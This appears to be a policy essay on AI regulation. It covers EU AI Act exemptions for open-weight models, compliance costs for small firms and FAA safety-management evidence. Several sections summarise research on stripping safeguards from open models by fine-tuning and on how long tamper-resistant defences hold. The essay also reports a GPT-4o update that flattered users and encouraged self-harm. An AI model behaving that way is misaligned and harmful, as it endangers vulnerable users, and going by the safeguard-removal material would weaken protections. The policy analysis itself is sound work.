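Safety advocates suspect the large companies of wanting rules that are too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, served the company's business interests and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft. The Institute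 for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's proposal, finding that it specified pre-emption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would depend on.

These critics have better evidence than Sacks does, because both companies proposed pre-empting state laws. A national law with modest duties could spare a large developer stricter rules in several states, but a startup below the thresholds would gain little because the state frontier laws already exempt it. Raising the threshold wouldn't remove the large developer's advantage. To do that, legislators would have to make the federal duties at least as strict as the state duties they replace, or let states keep stricter rules for the largest developers.

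## Whether developers who release models openly should be exempt

Openness is a separate question from size, because organisations of every kind publish model weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, among those that released new language models in 2025. They include Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM and an academic research group. A volunteer project with no income can publish on the same site.

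An exemption for open releases would therefore cover some of the world's richest companies as well as unpaid volunteers. The main arguments for it are that outsiders can inspect a published model and that its developer can't control what they do with it.

### What EU law exempts

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as a CV-sorting tool, and for the general-purpose models inside them.

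Article 2(12) exempts AI systems that developers release under free and open-source licences, unless the systems are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to transparency duties under Article 50, as chatbots and deepfake generators are. The Act places substantial duties only on these excluded systems, so the exemption removes very few duties. If the ten-person CV-sorting company published its whole product under an open licence, it would still need a risk-management process and a quality management system (QMS).

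Hobbyists get more protection from the definition of "placing on the market", which covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who publishes a model purely as a hobby may have no duties. But supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge, and the European Commission considers that an open-source release can be commercial supply. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other products would probably be covered.

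Article 53(2) partly exempts providers of open general-purpose models. As a rough guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a class for the most capable models.

| Provider's duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
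| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

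The risk-management mandate in the last row applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk and to no others, whether the model is open or closed. Open release removes paperwork, on the reasoning that publishing the weights, architecture and usage information already makes a model fairly transparent. The two copyright duties remain because published weights reveal little about the training data.

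The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer could release it openly and keep the exemption. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on every duty in the table. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones.

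A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but generally not by pointing to safety measures it has added. This restriction makes particular sense for open models, because users can remove those measures.

The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and this still applies when the supplier publishes an open general-purpose model. The requirement is poorly suited to open release. Read literally, it makes the CV-sorting company sign an agreement with the publisher of any open model it builds on, although the publisher may not know the company exists. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 53(2), which excuses the same publisher from writing documentation for such companies.

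### Which licences and business models qualify

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a model counts as open source only if anyone is free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies above a certain number of users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences appear to fail because they require a separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

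Developers may require users to credit them and to release modified versions on the same terms. They may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. They may check users' identities for safety reasons, as long as they don't discriminate, for example by country of origin.

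The developer must also not make money from access to the model. A start-up that publishes a model anyone can download and use for free, and sells optional technical support, keeps the exemption. If it lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses, it loses the exemption and must write both sets of documentation. It also loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own website and the site carries paid advertisements, or if users must hand over personal data for anything except the model's security. The Commission disregards payments between microenterprises, but this doesn't help the ten-person CV-sorting company.

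These details matter more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The guidelines give the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for an SME that breaches the high-risk rules, the maximum is the lower of the two. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

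Open weights make a model easier to modify, and the Commission counts a modified model as a new one if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

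For the model that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold for becoming a provider is 2 × 10²⁴. If a start-up trains this model on another 300 million tokens, it uses 6 × 100 billion parameters × 300 million tokens, or 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about one eleven-thousandth of the threshold. A developer that crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case all the duties for models with systemic risk apply.

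This is a large relief for small companies. The CV-sorting company can adapt an open model without taking on any duties for the model, though it remains the provider of its hiring tool. But the same relief covers a person who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards, which also takes little compute. The European Commission could argue that such a change significantly increases systemic risk, since the compute figure is only indicative. However, its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, so the original developer is usually the only one with duties for the model.

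### What changed in 2026

Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 2(12) or the rules on general-purpose models. They also did not delay the duties for those models, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

A prohibition added to the EU AI Act applies to open-source systems too. Since 2 December 2026, the date given in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification".

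The European Union's legislators wrote in the preamble that any later corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and gave open-source releases as an example. The publisher of an open image generator must therefore build in safeguards before release, but authorities should expect less of the publisher once other people have copies.

It's unclear what counts as a "significant" modification. If an hour of fine-tuning counts, a developer could comply with safeguards that withstand only an hour of it. The ban applies to systems, so a developer that publishes only the weights might also argue that it isn't covered because it has released a model, not a system.

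### The case for exemption

In July 2023, while legislators were negotiating the AI Act, six organisations that develop, host or promote open AI, including Hugging Face, GitHub and the research group EleutherAI, published a joint position paper. They asked legislators to make clear that publishing AI components in a public repository would not in itself create duties under the Act.

The most recent statement from an open developer is more cautious. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They argue that openness lets outside researchers look for bugs and biases and check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. Some safety research also requires direct access to a model's parameters. Casper and colleagues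 give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent researchers to study a model close to the frontier.

This is good evidence that openness helps people find faults, but it is a weaker reason to excuse developers from looking for faults themselves, because outsiders usually start after the release, when nobody can withdraw the model. Most developers of open-weight models also keep their training data and code private, which limits what outsiders can check.

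Another argument for an exemption is that contributors to open projects often earn nothing from them and can't see who uses the result. A volunteer couldn't meet a duty to monitor users, but could still test the model before publishing it. Lack of revenue doesn't justify exempting Google or Alibaba.

Supporters of exemption also fear that duties would concentrate the field in a few companies. Tse and colleagues list lower barriers to entry among the main benefits of open weights. If open release became expensive, a large company could keep its models on its own servers and charge for access, while universities and volunteer groups might stop publishing. Start-ups that build on free models would then lose their suppliers, as many of them feared would happen under California's SB 1047.

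This argument is convincing for small models, but much less so for those near the frontier. A developer that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training can afford to test the model. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to the most capable open-weight models to avoid burdening everyone else, but they don't ask for those models to be exempt. They accept that the benefits of openness don't settle whether a developer should release a particular model.

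### The case against exemption

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but everyone who had already downloaded it would still have a working copy.

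Users can also remove the safeguards. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are separate programs, which anyone running the model can switch off. Users can train away the refusals built into the model itself, and people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned for this purpose. The same researchers report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

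Safeguards can also fail by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A small company that adapts an open model for customer service might therefore make it less safe without noticing.

The strongest argument against an exemption is that publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's chances to catch or correct a mistake. The developer of a closed model can catch a mistake before release, notice it later in the usage logs, or correct it after a complaint. With an open-weight model, no one else can assess the model before it spreads. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set lower warning levels for dangerous capabilities than developers of closed models do.

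Open release doesn't make every danger worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open weights increase that risk. They also note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes costly hardware and expertise, which prevents many would-be criminals from doing it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add to what closed models already pose. These points weaken the case for banning open releases, but not the case for testing a model before release, since a developer can't know which dangers apply without testing.

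### Which parts of a safety management system an open developer can carry out

A start-up with five employees might plan to publish a general-purpose model that can answer chemistry questions well. If it had to run a system like the one aviation requires, it could complete some of the four components but would largely fail at others.

A developer that releases models openly could write a safety policy as easily as a closed developer. The policy would state who decides on a release, what test result would stop it and how employees can raise concerns. A loosely organised volunteer project would first have to decide who is in charge. The European Commission usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, which gives such groups a reason to choose their coordinator deliberately.

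Safety risk management is possible before an open release, but it takes more work than for a closed model. The start-up would test what the model knows about making toxic substances, then fine-tune it as an attacker might and test it again. If the second result was alarming, the start-up could not rely on a filter, because users could delete it. It would have to change the training, publish a weaker model or keep this one on its own servers.

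The start-up can't do most of safety assurance. The air tour company in the FAA's example could check that all four pilots were flying the new route, but the start-up can't see what anyone does with its model. It also has no list of users to warn, whereas the aircraft manufacturer with the badly calibrated tool had one. It can read public bug reports, look at modified versions that people upload, and publish a corrected model. Conscientious users may switch to it, but someone who exploits the fault will keep the old one.

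Researchers are working on ways to trace how models spread, for instance by comparing weights to see which models descend from others. Casper and colleagues say that mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The spread of models also makes recalls difficult for regulators. The Commission can request that a provider recall a general-purpose model from the market, but the provider of an open model can do little more than take down its own download page.

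In a staged release, the start-up could offer the model through its own servers for several months, watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights and giving up control. But hosting a large model costs money, so this suits companies better than volunteers.

The start-up can also do part of safety promotion. It can't train its users, but it can publish instructions, known dangers and rules for acceptable use. Developers usually put this information in a model card, a document that accompanies the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticises these cards for concentrating on performance instead of safety. It also finds that use policies are often missing or not binding, and licences frequently conflict with them. The paper proposes a safety section for every card and standard templates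 for use policies, which would place little burden on a small team.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Because users can delete external filters, researchers have tried to make the models themselves resist tampering. They often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small update to the model's weights.

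Removing dangerous material from the training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after initial training. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

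Even so, an attacker could continue for a few thousand more training steps, and Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of this length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that finding good data on the dangerous subject may be harder. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers. A later evaluation also found that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective.

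Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. In cybersecurity, attack and defence rely on so much of the same knowledge that removing one may damage the other.

Filtering a model's initial training data is the most durable safeguard researchers have found, but only the organisation that first trains the model can do it, not a ten-person company that later fine-tunes it. This is a good reason to place the main duty on the original developer.

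### What open developers publish about risk

Casper and colleagues also read the technical reports for the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations they studied and counted how many mentioned each of five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Safety-related selection of training data | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Tests of what the model does after tampering | 1 |
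| Staged release | 0 |
| Methods for tracing the model's spread | 0 |

Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss included tampering tests, and the company published a separate paper about them. Two of the six reports that mentioned data selection gave it no more than three sentences. A developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it, and several published separate filtering models that the count leaves out. The reports date from 2025 or earlier, and practice may have improved since. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards, but the company published its framework with Concordia AI in November 2026.

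These gaps weaken the EU's reason for the documentation exemption. The documents that Article 53(2) waives would describe how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Legislators assumed that openness would supply enough of this information, but published weights don't show whether anyone tested the model for dangerous uses. An open developer must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations to qualify for the exemption. The Commission could ask developers to include safety test results, which would add little work for those that had already run the tests.

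### The steward model in EU cybersecurity law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers the security of software and connected devices, created a lighter set of duties for some open-source organisations. A company that sells a product is a manufacturer and has full duties, even if the product contains open-source code that others wrote for free. People who only contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for have none. The lighter duties apply to an "open-source software steward", an organisation such as a foundation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer.

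A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with authorities and, as far as it is involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

The AI Act has no such category. A version for AI might require a university group or volunteer project to write a short safety policy, run a standard set of tests before each release, publish the results and name someone to receive reports. The FAA treats lone pilots similarly, letting them skip the duties that need other people but still requiring them to analyse their hazards.

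The comparison with software security has limits, though. Most users want a foundation's fix for a vulnerability because the fault endangers them, but someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a safer version. The steward system also relies on manufacturers, who must make sure the finished product is secure.

The company that sells a hiring tool built on an open model is the equivalent of the manufacturer, because it must manage the tool's risks under the AI Act. When a criminal downloads the same model and runs it at home, no such company is involved. Light duties for the publisher are therefore reasonable when a model is likely to do harm mainly through products that other companies must make safe. They are much harder to defend when a model could help someone cause a catastrophe directly, and the EU is right to require the same risk management from open and closed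 developers of such models.

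## What compliance costs and whether the burden falls hardest on small organisations

Most arguments for lighter duties depend on the claim that part of the cost of compliance is fixed, and so takes a larger share of a small organisation's revenue. If the whole cost grew in proportion to staff or fleet size, small organisations would have no special grounds for complaint.

The two main official estimates, one from the FAA and one from a study for the European Commission, assume the size of the fixed part of compliance costs instead of measuring it, and their assumptions are nearly opposite.

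### The FAA's figures

The FAA estimates the cost of its 2024 rule at $47.4 million a year, averaged over five years. Charter firms and other Part 135 operators pay $35.3 million of this, or about $19,000 each. Air tour operators pay $7.1 million, or about $10,000 each. Manufacturers pay nearly all the rest.

For an operator with one to nine aircraft, the agency expects a one-time cost of $8,100 to $41,180 and a yearly cost of $4,730 to $42,580. It calculates that neither exceeds 0.7% of such a firm's receipts. Its figures for larger fleets show how it arrived at these numbers.

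| Aircraft | One-time cost | One-time cost per aircraft | Yearly cost | Yearly cost per aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $8,100 | $8,100 | $4,730 | $4,730 |
| 9 | $41,180 | $4,576 | $42,580 | $4,731 |
| 49 | $224,180 | $4,575 | $231,820 | $4,731 |
| 100 | $457,500 | $4,575 | $473,100 | $4,731 |
| 500 | $2,287,510 | $4,575 | $2,365,510 | $4,731 |

The FAA calculated an average cost per aircraft and multiplied it by the size of the fleet. This method can't show whether small operators pay more for their size, because it assumes they don't. The only sign of a fixed cost is the set-up figure for a single aircraft, which is $8,100 instead of about $4,575.

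The 0.7% ceiling also excludes the smallest air tour businesses. In a footnote, the FAA estimates that businesses with fewer than five employees would spend 1.8% of annual receipts on set-up and 1.1% on yearly costs. These percentages imply receipts of around $440,000 a year. Bruce Adams, the Santa Fe owner-pilot with two aircraft, would pay about $9,460 a year on the FAA's model, slightly more than the revenue from six of the $1,500 fares he mentioned in his letter.

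The agency's paperwork estimate, in the same rule, suggests the opposite. It assigns every Part 135 operator 86 hours over three years for the declaration of compliance, the safety policy, the written procedures, hazard notices and records. At the FAA's hourly rate of $92.53, this costs about $8,000. That is more than a third of what the FAA expects a firm with one aircraft to spend on compliance in those three years, but less than half of one per cent for a firm with 100 aircraft. The 86 hours may only be an average that the FAA used to work out a national total. Still, a lone pilot and an operator with 100 aircraft must each write one safety policy, so some of this cost must be fixed regardless of size.

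The FAA based its average costs on a small number of firms in its voluntary programme, and warned that the true costs could be higher or lower. Firms that volunteered probably found a safety management system (SMS) easier to set up than most other firms would, which suggests the averages are too low. The FAA's total also includes the cost of finding hazards but not the cost of the repairs, detours and cancelled flights that make passengers safer, because nobody knows yet what hazards operators will find.

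### What operators say it costs

LifeFlight of Maine, a small air ambulance operator, told the FAA that its own costs had been about three times the draft estimate. The agency replied that it couldn't assess this without more detail.

Phoenix Air Group, which already had an SMS, reported that some of its hazard fixes cost nothing, while others required aircraft modifications that added hundreds of thousands of dollars per installation and kept each aircraft out of service for weeks. A large operator can usually fly another aircraft in the meantime, but a firm with only one loses all its income until the work is finished.

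The biggest uncertainty for small firms is whether they will have to hire someone. One operator at an industry webinar asked whether he needed a compliance officer, whose salary he put at $60,000, according to Informa Markets. In the FAA's model, costs don't reach that figure until a fleet has about 13 aircraft. Another operator at the webinar, with three aircraft and eight pilots, did everything on pen and paper and asked if that was good enough. If it is, the FAA's figure of about $14,000 a year for three aircraft may be too high. The cost to a small firm therefore depends heavily on what inspectors accept, and they won't start assessing most of these systems until 2027.

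More recent reports suggest that time is scarcer than money. AIN's *In Face of Barriers, SMS Is Picking Up Steam*, published a year after the rule, reports that the head of the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body, named a lack of staff to work on the system as the main barrier. AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* reports that more than a quarter of the helicopter and other vertical-flight operators in an industry survey were unprepared or had only just begun. Smaller operators often cited limited resources or relied on outside consultants.

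These accounts come from a few firms and their trade associations, some of which were objecting to the rule when they gave their figures. They make the FAA's estimates for small firms look optimistic, but don't provide better ones.

### The EU's 2021 estimates

Before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission paid for a study of what such a law would cost. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) based its estimates on an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. A company that did none of the required work already would spend about 17% more, or €29,000, to meet five requirements covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy. Certification by an outside body would add €23,000. The study estimated the cost of requirements in an early policy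 paper, because the Act's text did not exist yet.

A quality management system (QMS) costs much more. The study estimates that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,050 to set it up and bring one product to market, then €71,400 a year to maintain it. Most of the yearly cost is the salary of one full-time employee.

These figures come mainly from interviews with one expert, who worked on health software at Philips and described an imaginary medical device company with 100 employees. The researchers then presented the figures at a workshop, where six of the 11 survey respondents thought they were the most realistic estimates.

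To estimate the cost for smaller companies, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of the set-up and audit costs are fixed and half are proportional to the number of staff. They treated the yearly costs as entirely fixed. The table applies their formula to three companies, each with a turnover of €150,000 per employee.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee | Share of turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
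| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 | 12% to 17% |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 | 3% to 4% |
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 | 2% to 3% |

On these numbers, the ten-person CV-sorting company pays more than six times as much per employee as a company with 100 employees. In later years, the smaller company spends nearly 5% of its turnover on compliance, compared with about 0.5% for the larger one.

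Two of the assumptions look too pessimistic for this company. A provider of hiring software can normally assess its own product, so it doesn't need the outside audits, which make up €46,000 to €67,000 of its first-year bill. A company of ten is also unlikely to have one employee work full-time on the QMS. If an existing employee spends a quarter of their time on it, the company saves another €46,800. That leaves a first-year cost of €84,000 to €139,000, or about 6% to 9% of turnover. The company of 100, if it also skips the audits but keeps its full-time employee, pays 1% to 2%. The small company's cost is still four to five times as large a share of turnover, but this result assumes that half of the set-up cost is fixed, and the study had no data from companies of different sizes to support that assumption.

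The study also left out two costs that are probably worse for small companies: lost sales while they wait for certification, and outside legal advice, which large companies need less often because they employ lawyers. The researchers found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour, so 100 hours of advice could cost €25,000 to €160,000. They expected competition to leave very little difference between small and large companies in the long run. That is hard to reconcile with their model, in which every company needs a full-time compliance employee.

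### The €31 billion figure

The study's numbers soon appeared in headlines in a different form. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller's press release for the Center for Data Innovation, put the costs for a typical small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, by Haataja and Bryson, describes the center as a "high-profile US lobbyist".

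The think tank CEPS, which had led the study, published a correction, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It explains that the lobby group probably got €31 billion by applying the 17% to all investment in AI. The study had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and that many companies already did part of the work. Its projections for 2021 to 2025, including certification, add up to about €4.4 billion, a seventh of the lobby group's figure.

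CEPS's objection that the €400,000 was too high is less convincing. It suggested that the center had simply added the highest set-up cost to the yearly cost, but the study adds the same costs and gives €401,450 as the most that a company of 100 people would pay in its first year. The press release is misleading instead because it presents this maximum as what a typical small company could expect to pay, when it applies only to a company that has no quality management system and needs outside audits.

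### What companies have reported since

Better figures don't exist yet because the high-risk duties haven't started. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal to amend the Act, admits that there are "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs. It repeats the Commission's 2021 estimate of at most about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking some systems. The estimate is far below the study's figures for a QMS, mainly because it assumes that the company already does most of what the law requires, so a start-up with no written procedures can't rely on it.

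In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to apply parts of the Act early. It received 44 responses, about a quarter of them from companies with fewer than ten employees. A fifth of those that answered the question on standards expected their costs to be at least 80% higher if there were no official standards to follow. 54% said they had spent extra on the duty to train staff in AI, which already applied, because they didn't know what it required. About a third put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and a sixth at up to €50,000. The percentages combine companies of all sizes, so they don't show whether small ones paid more. Companies that sign a voluntary pledge are also probably better prepared than most.

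The European Commission also asked a panel of SMEs what they found hardest about the Act. The most common answer was uncertainty about which rules applied (30%), followed by access to standards and guidance (18%). Only 12% named a lack of resources. A company that is unsure whether the law covers its product has to pay for advice before it can start compliance work, and the price of that advice depends little on how many people the company employs.

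Relief based on company size seems to save much less than general changes to the rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports the Commission's estimate that its proposed amendments could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half would come from dropping the staff-training duty, which legislators later softened instead, and up to €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules. Extending SME relief to small mid-caps would save €2.5 million, less than 1% of the total. The estimate covers only administrative costs, and the Commission did not do a full impact assessment. Even so, it suggests that the new small mid-cap category matters much less to companies' budgets than its prominence in the political debate implied.

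### Evidence from older laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies that were more and less exposed to the law because of where they sold. Exposure reduced profits by about 8% and sales by about 2%. The fall in profits was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

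*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

The GDPR provides the best evidence that a broad digital law can hurt small companies most. But it also limits how companies may use personal data, and some of their lost profit was due to these limits rather than to paperwork. A risk-management mandate would not restrict most business models, so its effect should be smaller.

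Surveys of what companies spent on the GDPR give mixed results. Renda and colleagues list several, including one in Dublin in which nine out of ten SMEs spent €5,000 on preparations and more than four in ten larger firms spent over €20,000. Larger firms spent more in total, but a firm with ten times the staff and four times the bill, for example, would spend less than half as much per employee. Renda and colleagues also cite an estimate of £300 to £450 per employee and multiply it by 100 to get the cost for an average SME, which assumes, as the FAA did, that cost is proportional to size.

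Exempting small firms has its own cost if they avoid growing to keep the exemption. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, they found an unusually large number with just under 50 employees and far fewer just above. They estimated from this gap that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP in their main estimate, which assumes that wages can't easily fall, and 0.9% if wages adjust freely. Much of the loss comes from productive firms staying small.

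The French duties include works councils and other obligations that cost more than a hazard log, so an AI rule would probably distort growth less. An AI company can also increase its sales without hiring many people, so a staff threshold constrains it less. But companies that do grow past a threshold still take on the added duties. KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, argued that companies just above the SME limit have the same difficulties with compliance and raising capital as those just below it. As a lobby group, it had an interest in wider relief, but the French evidence supports its concern about duties that increase suddenly at a threshold.

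### What brings the fixed cost down

Software is the easiest cost to reduce. The FAA offers free access to its web platform and supplies worksheets that cover most of the risk analysis. In *Sizing SMS For Business Aviation*, a spring 2025 Aviation Week interview, NATA's Jenny Ann Urban describes an operator that tracks its hazards in an Excel spreadsheet.

Small companies can save money by sharing the design of a system. If 20 of them split an €80,000 design, each pays €4,000. AIN reports that the Air Charter Safety Foundation has built a low-cost SMS platform for small operators and a lighter version of its safety audit. In Europe, workshop participants suggested to Renda and colleagues that small companies could share the cost of a quality management system through common platforms, and noted that Singapore subsidises testing for SMEs.

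Sharing works best for parts that are the same everywhere, such as reporting forms, training slides and the layout of a hazard log. Urban warned operators against adopting another firm's system when it may not fit their own conditions. A template written for a company that flies business travellers between large airports won't cover hazards such as power lines in canyons. The ten-person CV company could copy another developer's incident form, but not its test results.

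Official standards save companies from interpreting the law themselves, but following them also takes work. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website written before the EU postponed its high-risk duties, says that a company realistically needs six to 12 months to implement one technical standard, and that European standards bodies were considering about 35 for the AI Act. No company would need all of them, but a ten-person firm that needed four and implemented them one at a time would need at least two years. A short standard for small companies, or a worked example for a common product such as a hiring tool, would probably help them more than a complete set. A regulatory sandbox can also help, because a company that can ask the authority directly needs less legal advice.

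AI may reduce the cost of writing the documents. A language model can draft a safety policy, turn an engineer's notes into technical documentation and update both when the product changes. By the 2021 study's formula, setting up the QMS and writing the documentation account for €51,000 to €106,000 of the ten-person company's total first-year cost of €177,000 to €252,000. If AI halved that part, the company would save €26,000 to €53,000. It would still have to test its software, investigate complaints and decide which risks to accept. AI also makes it easier to produce a convincing description of a process that nobody follows, so inspectors would have to rely less on documents and more on evidence that staff use them.

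A company remains responsible for managing its risks under all of these methods. The FAA allows a contractor to design an operator's SMS, run parts of it and train the operator's staff. But the operator remains fully responsible for compliance, and it can't give a contractor the role of accountable executive, the person who answers for the whole system. The EU's AI Act similarly places the duties on the provider even when another company developed the system for it. Someone inside the organisation must therefore understand the risks well enough to accept or reject them. This takes a small share of one executive's time in a large company, but in a one-pilot firm it takes the only pilot away from flying.

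## Whether a management system makes a small organisation safer

From 2015 to 2019, US charter firms and other Part 135 operators had 215 accidents that killed 121 people. The FAA judged that a safety management system (SMS) could have mitigated 35 of them, or about one in six. It said the same of four of the 33 accidents air tour operators had in those years. These counts are the main statistical support for extending the mandate to small operators, but they don't measure what an SMS achieves.

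### How the FAA arrived at 35 accidents

The agency's analysts looked at the causes of individual accidents, focusing on those with deaths or serious injuries, and asked whether an SMS could have addressed those causes. They did not compare operators that had an SMS with operators that didn't, so the 35 are accidents that look preventable in hindsight.

Suppose one of the tour company's helicopters had hit the unmarked power line in the canyon. An analyst would probably have added the crash to the list, because the company could have entered the line in a hazard log. But to prevent the crash, a pilot would have had to notice and report the line, the owner would have had to choose a change that worked, and every pilot would have had to follow it. If these steps had chances of 60%, 70% and 80%, the system would have prevented the crash about one time in three. At that rate, such systems would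 have prevented about 12 of the 35 accidents judged preventable.

The FAA had no real figures for the probability of mitigation, which it called "uncertain", and it described the rule's benefits without putting a value on them. When commenters asked for studies, it acknowledged a lack of studies showing lower accident rates under SMS.

The FAA did have some anecdotes from its voluntary programme. One participant reported that managers now took formal action on new low-risk problems in less than 90 days and on high-risk ones within hours. Another reported a substantial drop in the main risks it tracked. These reports suggest that a management system can change how a firm works, but they come from volunteers and don't include accident figures. A consultancy also told the FAA that operators at stage 3 of the voluntary IS-BAO standard had gone 20 years without a fatal accident. The FAA couldn't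 confirm this. Even if it is true, firms that seek such accreditation are probably more careful than most and might have had a good record anyway.

The rule costs Part 135 operators $35.3 million a year, and accidents among them killed about 24 people a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the rule has to prevent three or four deaths a year, or about one in seven, to cover its cost. If the 35 accidents caused half of the deaths, SMSs would have to prevent about three in ten of those. This is plausible if operators use their SMSs, but unlikely if they only keep the paperwork. This rough calculation leaves out the benefits of preventing injuries and wrecked aircraft, and the cost of fixing hazards.

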